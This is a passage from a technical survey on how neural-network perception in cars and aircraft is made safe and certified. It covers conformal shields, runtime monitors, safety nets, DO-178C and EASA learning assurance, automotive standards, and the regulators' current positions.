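Engineers can also make the controller more cautious when perception is uncertain. Miao and colleagues' method takes the perception model's estimate and finds the set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of those states were the true one. For example, if the model estimates that the car ahead is 12 metres away, but the true distance could be from 9 to 14 metres, the controller responds as if it were 9.

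They tested this in a driving simulator with a small YOLO detector, a lane-detection network, three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers, which makes 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the real networks, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios, and in the other 45 it hit the car ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and increased the average journey time by only 2.8%. The researchers chose extreme rain and fog, so the failure rate is not typical.

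In the 12 remaining failures, the true state was sometimes outside the calculated set, so the guarantee didn't apply. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. Nine of the 12 failures involved the same controller, although all three controllers used the same perception models. The accuracy a perception model needs depends partly on the controller that uses its output.

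Another approach is to block risky actions. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a simulated robot that stands in for an aircraft following a taxiway. Conformal prediction turns each camera image into a set of possible positions, and a *shield* allows an action only if it is acceptable in all of them. If the set includes both the left and right edges of the taxiway, the shield may reject every action and leave the robot stuck.

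The robot with the shield was generally less likely to leave the taxiway than one that acted on the network's single best estimate. With 95% sets, it also completed more runs. Raising the level to 99% or 99.5% reduced failures further, but the sets became so large that the robot was very likely to get stuck.

Scarbro and colleagues prove a limit on the failure rate only for perfect perception. If each permitted action carries a risk of at most λ, the probability of failure over *n* steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, provided the robot never gets stuck. With λ = 0.1, the strictest setting they tested, and 30 steps, the limit is 96%, too high to be useful. They don't yet have a limit for learned perception. Their calibration images came from random positions on the taxiway, but a robot with a shield visits some positions more often than others. They suggest collecting new images with the shield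 in place and repeating the calibration.

### Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

In many designs, a *runtime monitor* checks the perception model while it is in use and hands control to a *fallback controller* if the output looks unreliable. The fallback controller might brake gently, abort a landing or alert a pilot.

The fallback has to be safe from the moment it takes over. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the car needs 50. A warning 30 metres from an obstacle would be correct but too late. An aircraft on final approach can't stop by braking, so its fallback would be to climb away and try again.

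Valentin and colleagues developed a landing monitor that checks predicted runway corners against the runway's known shape. In one case, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No camera position was consistent with all four corners, so the monitor rejected them. When the researchers introduced the same error into their validation images, the mismatch scores were clearly different from those of normal predictions. This is good evidence that the monitor detects one large and distinctive mistake, but smaller mistakes will be harder to separate from normal predictions.

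Smaller mistakes require a lower threshold, which causes more false alarms. The monitor divides each mismatch by the uncertainty that the network predicted, then squares and adds the results. With four corners there are two independent checks, and if the predicted uncertainties are right, the probability that a normal image scores above a threshold *t* is

`P(false alarm) = e^(−t/2)`

A threshold of 9.2 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. At 30 images a second, that is a false alarm about every three seconds. A threshold of 23 reduces this to roughly one an hour, but a mismatch must then be about 1.6 times as large to trigger the monitor.

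The false-alarm rate also depends on the network's uncertainty estimates. Valentin and colleagues found their network's estimates slightly too small and suggest increasing them by about 20%. If the true errors were 20% larger than predicted, the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 9.2 would be about 4%, four times the intended rate. A pilot who receives that many warnings may start to ignore them, and a car that brakes for each one could cause a rear-end collision.

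### Detecting unfamiliar images

A geometric check needs an object of known shape. For other scenes, a monitor can measure how much an image or its features differ from the training data, and raise an alarm if the difference is large. Valentin and colleagues warn against using the network's own confidence for this, because a network can be very confident and badly wrong on unfamiliar images.

False alarms are a particular problem when the events a monitor must detect are rare. Suppose one image in 100,000 is dangerously unfamiliar, and a monitor detects 95% of such images but also flags 1% of ordinary ones. Only about one alarm in 1,000 would be genuine. Requiring alarms on several consecutive frames would remove some false ones but delay the response.

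A perception model can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. A monitor that detects only unfamiliar images would raise a false alarm when the model correctly finds a pedestrian in an unusual costume, but no alarm when it misses one in ordinary clothes who is half hidden by a parked car. Engineers also can't measure how well a monitor detects situations that nobody has thought of, since they have no examples to test it on.

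### Safety nets for networks with a known right answer

Some networks make mistakes that engineers can list completely before the system is used. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) studied aircraft collision-avoidance networks that replace a large table of advice. They ran each network on every entry in the table and stored the correct answer wherever the network was wrong. In use, the system rounds its inputs to the nearest table entry, returns the stored answer if there is one, and otherwise runs the network. This combination, called a *safety net*, agrees with the original table at every entry.

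| System | Entries | Network correct | Size of network | Size of stored mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal advice | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.2 MiB | 1.5 MiB |
| Vertical advice | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.4 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

For certification, the exhaustive check replaces a statistical estimate of how well the network handles inputs outside its training data. A worse network only makes the list of mistakes longer. The guarantee covers the table's entries but not the values between them, which the system rounds. An earlier design from 2021 covered continuous ranges by dividing the inputs into 304,000 boxes. It used verification tools to try to prove that the network's outputs matched the table throughout each box, and stored the table's answers for boxes where the proof failed.

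Christensen and colleagues emphasise the savings in memory, since a table for the full horizontal system needs at least 4 GiB. That comparison overstates the savings because the systems they tested are much simpler. Storing one byte of advice per entry would take about 2 MiB for the tested horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, in each case less than the safety net. They estimate that a more compact format would reduce the vertical safety net to about 20 MiB. Compression would matter more for the full system, which could have over a billion entries in each of its parts.

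Safety nets work when the inputs are few enough to list and the right answer to each is known, and neither is true of camera images. A safety net could correct a controller that acts on a perception model's estimates, but if the model estimated the position incorrectly, the safety net would return advice suited to that estimate instead of the actual position.

### What physics and a second sensor make provable

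Designs that are not purely data-driven can rely less on the perception model. In SMIRK, the emergency-braking system described earlier, the radar can't trigger braking unless the camera's detector also recognises a pedestrian.

An engineer could add a rule that ignores the camera in the most urgent cases:

`brake = (v > 0) and ((pedestrian(image) and d < 4 * v) or d < 1.5 * v)`

Now the car brakes for anything the radar picks up less than 1.5 seconds away, whatever the detector reports. An engineer can prove this from the code. Given bounds on the radar's errors and the car's braking distance, the engineer can also calculate the speeds at which the car will stop in time. But the car may brake unnecessarily for a metal plate or an overhead sign.

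How the system combines two sensors determines which mistakes become more common. Suppose a camera and a radar make independent mistakes, and each misses 1% of pedestrians and reports a pedestrian in 0.1% of empty scenes.

| Rule | Missed pedestrians | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor detects someone | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Brake only if both do | 1.99% | 0.0001% |

The weak point is the assumption that the sensors fail independently. If both sensors miss the same 0.5% of pedestrians, perhaps because a parked van hides them, the first rule misses at least 0.5%, which is 50 times the figure in the table. Radar and lidar fail for different physical reasons than cameras, which makes independence more plausible but doesn't prove it.

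Checks based on geometry or physics, such as the landing monitor, can prove that an output is impossible but not that a plausible one is correct.

### Whether perception is still the unproved link

Critics of this approach can argue that it proves the easy part. Engineers could already analyse controllers, but the harder claim, that the perception model's error stays within its bound, still rests on tests for every camera-based system described in this section. The generative-model approach to taxiing includes the network in the proof, but the proof then relies on the generated images resembling real ones.

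Even so, the division makes the untested part of the argument smaller and more precise. It replaces the claim that the detector works, which is too vague to test, with one that a single drive can disprove, such as that the offset error stays below 0.5 metres. The proof also shows which errors matter. In the lane-keeping example, a one-metre error is harmless in the middle of the lane but dangerous at its edge, so engineers can concentrate their tests near the edge.

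Whether tests are enough depends on the failure rate the system can tolerate. If a car has a reliable fallback and can tolerate one perception failure in 1,000 drives, testers need about 3,000 drives without a failure, by the rule of three. That is feasible. An aircraft that depends on its camera alone would need a far lower failure rate than test landings could demonstrate.

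## What certification rules ask for, and where learned perception fits

Aviation authorities faced the same problem with ordinary software decades ago, because nobody can test a flight-control program for three billion hours either. They responded by judging how engineers write and check the program. Their main standard is DO-178C, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, EASA, both accept. It lists objectives that the developer must meet but sets no failure rate for software. A trained network can meet only some of these objectives.

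### What DO-178C requires

The number of objectives depends on how much harm a failure could do. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) explains that a safety assessment gives each piece of software a level from A to E. The table lists these levels with the failure rates that the rules for large aeroplanes allow for the aircraft function as a whole.

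| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Allowed rate per flight hour | Objectives | Code that tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 71 | every condition within a decision |
| B | hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 | every decision |
| C | major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | every statement |
| D | minor | 1 in 1,000 | 26 | no requirement |
| E | none | no limit | 0 | no requirement |

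The level depends on how the aircraft uses the software. A detector that points out other aircraft to a pilot who is also looking for them might be level C. The same detector would be level A if an airliner relied on it alone to avoid collisions.

At levels A to C, engineers break each requirement down until it is detailed enough to write code from. Reviewers then trace requirements to code and back, as they could for the braking rule described earlier. This lets them find any required function that is missing and any code without a matching requirement, which may do something nobody asked for.

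*Structural coverage* measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. Take the line

`brake = pedestrian and (v > 0) and (d < 4 * v)`

At 10 metres per second, with a pedestrian 30 metres away, removing the pedestrian changes the result, and so does moving the pedestrian to 60 metres. But no realistic pair of tests can isolate the effect of `v > 0`. If *v* is zero or negative, `d < 4 * v` is true only when the distance is negative. The check is therefore redundant unless the radar can report a negative distance. Ordinary testing could easily have missed this, but now the engineer has to justify the check or delete it.

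### Full coverage from a single image

The program that runs a simple ReLU network is short. It repeats two lines for every unit:

`total = bias + sum(weight * input)`
`output = total if total > 0 else 0`

Processing any photograph runs both lines of code. A typical network has thousands of units, and some of their totals will be positive and others negative, so the same photograph also covers both outcomes of the only decision. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, confirms that a single test case can give 100% coverage.

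Structural coverage measures only code, but what a network has learned is in its weights, which the program reads as data. Coverage would be the same if the weights were random numbers and the network could detect nothing. Engineers could instead count the combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that their tests produce. That would reveal more about the network's behaviour, but even a network with 300 ReLUs has far too many combinations to test.

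### What a trained detector can supply

The other objectives give mixed results. The table groups the main ones.

| DO-178C objective | What a trained detector can supply |
|---|---|
| Requirements for the software as a whole | Percentages, such as the share of pedestrians it may miss, but no definition of a pedestrian |
| Detailed requirements and code that traces to them | Yes for the program that runs the network, no for the weights |
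| Tests of every requirement on normal inputs | Yes, on a sample of images |
| Tests on abnormal inputs | Partly, because nobody can list all the unusual scenes |
| Structural coverage | Yes, but it reveals nothing about detection |
| Limits on running time and memory | Yes, often more easily than for other programs |
| Control of versions | Yes, if the weights and training data are included |

Running time is easy to limit because most networks do the same number of operations on every image. Steps that depend on the number of boxes, such as removing duplicates, need a separate limit.

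Most of the objectives that are hard for a neural network to meet first apply at level C. Level D requires testing against the overall requirements, but not tracing them to the code or measuring structural coverage, so a network can meet it much as ordinary software does. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a network that finds and reads airport signs. Its developers had already shown that an earlier version could comply with level D, and they then proposed reaching level C with two networks of different design, a standard technique in which independent parts back each other up.

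This argument depends on the two networks failing independently, which is doubtful if they learned from similar photographs. EASA's current guidance also appears to rule out this approach for learned components, because it says no item within such a component should have its assurance level reduced. The case study shows how a developer could argue for level C, but it is not an approval.

### EASA's learning assurance

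EASA replaces the objectives that don't fit with *learning assurance*. Its March 2024 concept paper defines this as planned actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the resulting model performs, generalises and withstands disturbances well enough. Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, from requirements down to code and back up through tests. EASA adds a second V for data, training and checks on the trained model, which makes the diagram a W.

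The process starts with the operational design domain. For a runway detector, it might specify ranges of distance, height, sun angle, visibility, runway width and surface. Dividing each of these six conditions into four ranges gives 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. By the rule of three, supporting a failure rate of at most 0.1% would take about 3,000 images for each combination, or about 12 million in total. In practice, a developer has to argue that many combinations behave alike.

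Developers must also be able to trace every dataset to its source and repeat each processing step, and the test images must not overlap with the training images. An avionics company could hardly meet these requirements for a backbone such as DINOv3, whose training images came mainly from Instagram.

EASA also asks for a limit on how much worse the model can perform in use than in training. Its example comes from statistical learning theory:

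`gap < √( (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )`

Here *n* is the number of training images and δ is the probability that the limit fails. The VC dimension, *d*, measures how complicated a pattern this type of network can fit. Suppose *d* is 21 million, the number of parameters in the smallest DINOv3 student, although the true value is probably higher. Even with 1.7 billion labelled images and δ = 0.05, the limit would allow the error rate in use to be 25 percentage points above the rate in training.

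EASA acknowledges that these limits are often too loose for large networks, and points to limits calculated from a separate test set. With 5,000 independent test images, a standard formula gives a gap of at most 1.7 points, whatever the network's size. This limit is much more useful, but it assumes that the images encountered in operation come from the same mix as the test images.

Other objectives require developers to analyse how much the training result depends on random starting weights, and to check how converting the finished model to another format affects its behaviour. Robustness tests must include bad weather, images from outside the design domain and adversarial examples. EASA calls formal methods promising for the robustness objective but says they appear limited to "local evaluations", such as checking robustness around one image.

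ForMuLA, a 2023 study by EASA and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, examined formal methods using a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing from sensor readings. The properties to be verified included that the estimate stays stable under small changes in the readings and gets shorter when the readings indicate more wear. As with ACAS Xu, the inputs have physical meanings, so the study supports using proofs as certification evidence for that kind of network but not for a pedestrian detector.

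For now, EASA will not accept learned components at level A or B. It limits models trained without labels to level D, because the evidence that they generalise is less mature. A detector built on DINOv3 combines a backbone trained without labels and a decoder trained with them, so it is unclear which limit applies. If EASA applied the level D limit, the best current backbones could not be used even at level C.

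### Where the aviation rules stand

These limits come from guidance, which EASA applies to individual projects through special conditions. EASA is still developing binding rules and published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026 and EASA had yet to publish its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, which extends the guidance to systems that can operate with no human present.

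An industry committee run jointly by the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International is writing a more detailed standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. In August 2025, the two bodies aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). In late October 2026, EUROCAE's web page for the committee, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The first edition will cover only levels C and D. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A or B.

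The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. Its 2024 roadmap starts with models that don't change in service and with less critical functions. For each new design, the FAA and the applicant agree on what evidence is needed and record it in an *issue paper*. The FAA has approved such a paper for a small Collins network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network's function is level D and involves no perception.

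The FAA is also concerned that ED-324 puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished model. It wants applicants to measure properties of the model itself, such as expected error, sensitivity to changes in the input and how completely the data cover the design domain. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA and EASA agreed in June 2026 to hold regular leadership reviews of their approval routes for new technology.

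### How close learned perception is to approval in aircraft

The project furthest along appears to be a camera system from the Swiss company Daedalean that detects other aircraft. In June 2025, AIN reported that the FAA and EASA had completed two of four planned audits, and that the company was aiming for level C and expected approval by the end of the year. That October, AOPA, a US pilots' association, wrote that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified in civil aviation. EASA's AI programme manager later said that an AI-based traffic detector might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

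There is no clear sign that this has happened. EASA's (2026) summary of its AI work, prepared for a September conference of aviation authorities, lists guidance, proposed rules and research but no approved perception system. Even if Daedalean succeeds, a level C approval would cover a system that helps a pilot look for traffic, not one the aircraft depends on.

### Faults and missed pedestrians in cars

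Carmakers use two main safety standards, which deal with different causes of harm. ISO 26262 covers hardware and software faults, such as a memory error that deletes a pedestrian's bounding box. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough, such as when the detector never recognises a pedestrian because of low sun.

ISO 26262 rates each hazard from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most demanding level. The rating depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could prevent the harm. Unexpected full braking on a motorway can get a high rating because the driver has little chance to react. Failing to brake for a pedestrian usually gets a lower rating if the car has a driver, because the driver is still responsible for watching the road. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*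 (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) describes cars that combine ASIL D braking and steering with ASIL B perception.

The ratings rise when there is no driver. ISO 26262 then lets engineers divide an ASIL D requirement between two independent parts that each meet ASIL B requirements, such as a camera channel and a lidar channel, but they again need evidence that the parts are independent. The standard sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, including fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours at ASIL D, but it sets no such target for missed pedestrians.

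ISO 21448 divides driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers must make the known hazardous situations acceptably safe and search for unknown hazardous ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They choose the acceptance criterion themselves and must justify it. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI components, including how to specify, collect and maintain datasets. Neither document requires a formal proof about the neural network.

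### Safety cases

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, asks for a safety case that covers the whole vehicle, the kind of argument that Waymo uses to approve new releases. Part of one for a driverless car might look like this:

- Claim: the car avoids pedestrians on city streets at up to 30 mph.
- Argument: the camera or the lidar detects every pedestrian in time to stop, and the two rarely fail together.
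- Evidence: results for each sensor by distance, lighting and clothing; a count of joint failures; measured stopping distances.
- Monitoring: the company investigates every late detection on the road and withdraws the claim if they exceed a stated rate.

An assessor can challenge each step of a safety case, for instance by asking whether the test included people in wheelchairs. A safety case suits learned perception because it can combine proofs about the braking code with statistics about the detector. It also leaves a lot to judgement. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for the detector, and the company that wants to sell the car writes the argument.

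### Who lets a driverless car onto the road

In the EU, a national authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Regulation 2022/1426 sets the procedure for fully automated vehicles. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety management, examines its safety argument and checks the results with tests on tracks and roads. The manufacturer must then report on safety in service. As adopted, the regulation limits production to small series, which for passenger cars means at most 1,500 of each type per year.

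The regulation's indicative target is one death per 10 million hours of operation. This is a hundred times less strict than the one-in-a-billion rate used in aviation, but the road figure counts deaths from all causes within the system, while the aviation figure covers only one type of failure. By the rule of three, demonstrating the road target would take 30 million hours without a death, about twice Waymo's total to mid-2026.

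The US does not require federal approval before a car is sold. Manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and require recalls afterwards. The standards include tests of particular functions, such as emergency braking, but not of a driverless car's perception as a whole. Some states also require permits. California has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment.

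### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to maintain it throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example by having backup systems. Where relevant, developers must protect them against adversarial examples and tampered training data. The Act specifies no failure rate or perturbation size, and Levy and Perl argue that regulators therefore cannot check whether a system's risk is acceptable.

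These duties mostly don't apply directly to cars and aircraft. The Act leaves both to their existing safety laws and requires the EU to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. EASA responded for aviation with NPA 2025-07. The corresponding duties for a car's camera system will come from future type-approval rules.

The application dates therefore matter more for other products. The Act originally set August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for those built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

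### Whether statistical and process evidence is enough

Levy and Perl want an authority to set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. A developer would then obtain a statistical certificate that the network meets the limit. This would separate the political question of how much risk to accept from the technical question of measuring it, and would work for networks of any size.

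Supporters of such evidence can also point out that aviation has never required proof that software is free of errors. An authority can approve a level A program even if no one has measured its failure rate. Levy and Perl state that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. That record excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which software followed its requirements by pushing the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading. The record is still good evidence that the process prevents programming errors.

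The record does not automatically carry over to learning assurance. Tracing and coverage work for ordinary code because they expose specific mistakes, such as the redundant check in the braking line. An auditor who examines a network's training records can find missing data or a contaminated test set, but can't find the weights that will make the network miss a pedestrian. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a firmer position in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. It considers systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track their decision-making, and says AI must meet the same standards as any other aircraft system.

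This objection is more serious at levels A and B than at C and D. If the detector were allotted a function's entire allowed failure rate, the rule of three would require 3,000 failure-free hours at level D and 300,000 at level C. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year could collect the hours for level C in one year, but they would need a century for level B and 10,000 years for level A. Statistical evidence can therefore provide much of the support for approval at levels C and D. At A and B, approving a detector on statistical evidence alone would mean accepting far weaker evidence than its allowed failure rate requires.

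### Why cars can use perception that airliners can't

Road regulators compare a new system with human drivers, who would not meet the aviation standard. At the US rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles and an average speed of 30 mph, driving causes about four deaths per 10 million hours, which is 400 times the rate allowed for a single catastrophic failure in an airliner. A perception system can therefore fail far more often than an aircraft system is allowed to and still make roads safer.

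A car can also stop when its perception fails, which is usually safer than continuing, and a car crash typically endangers fewer people than the loss of an airliner. A US carmaker can certify a vehicle itself, sell it, and correct a fault by recall, while an aircraft manufacturer first needs the aviation authority's approval.

Most cars with learned perception still have a driver who is legally responsible for what the system misses. An emergency-braking system that misses 7% of pedestrians can still prevent many collisions that the driver would not have avoided. The same miss rate would be unacceptable in a driverless car that relied on that detector alone, so the developer of a driverless car needs other sensors, a fallback and evidence about how the whole system performs.
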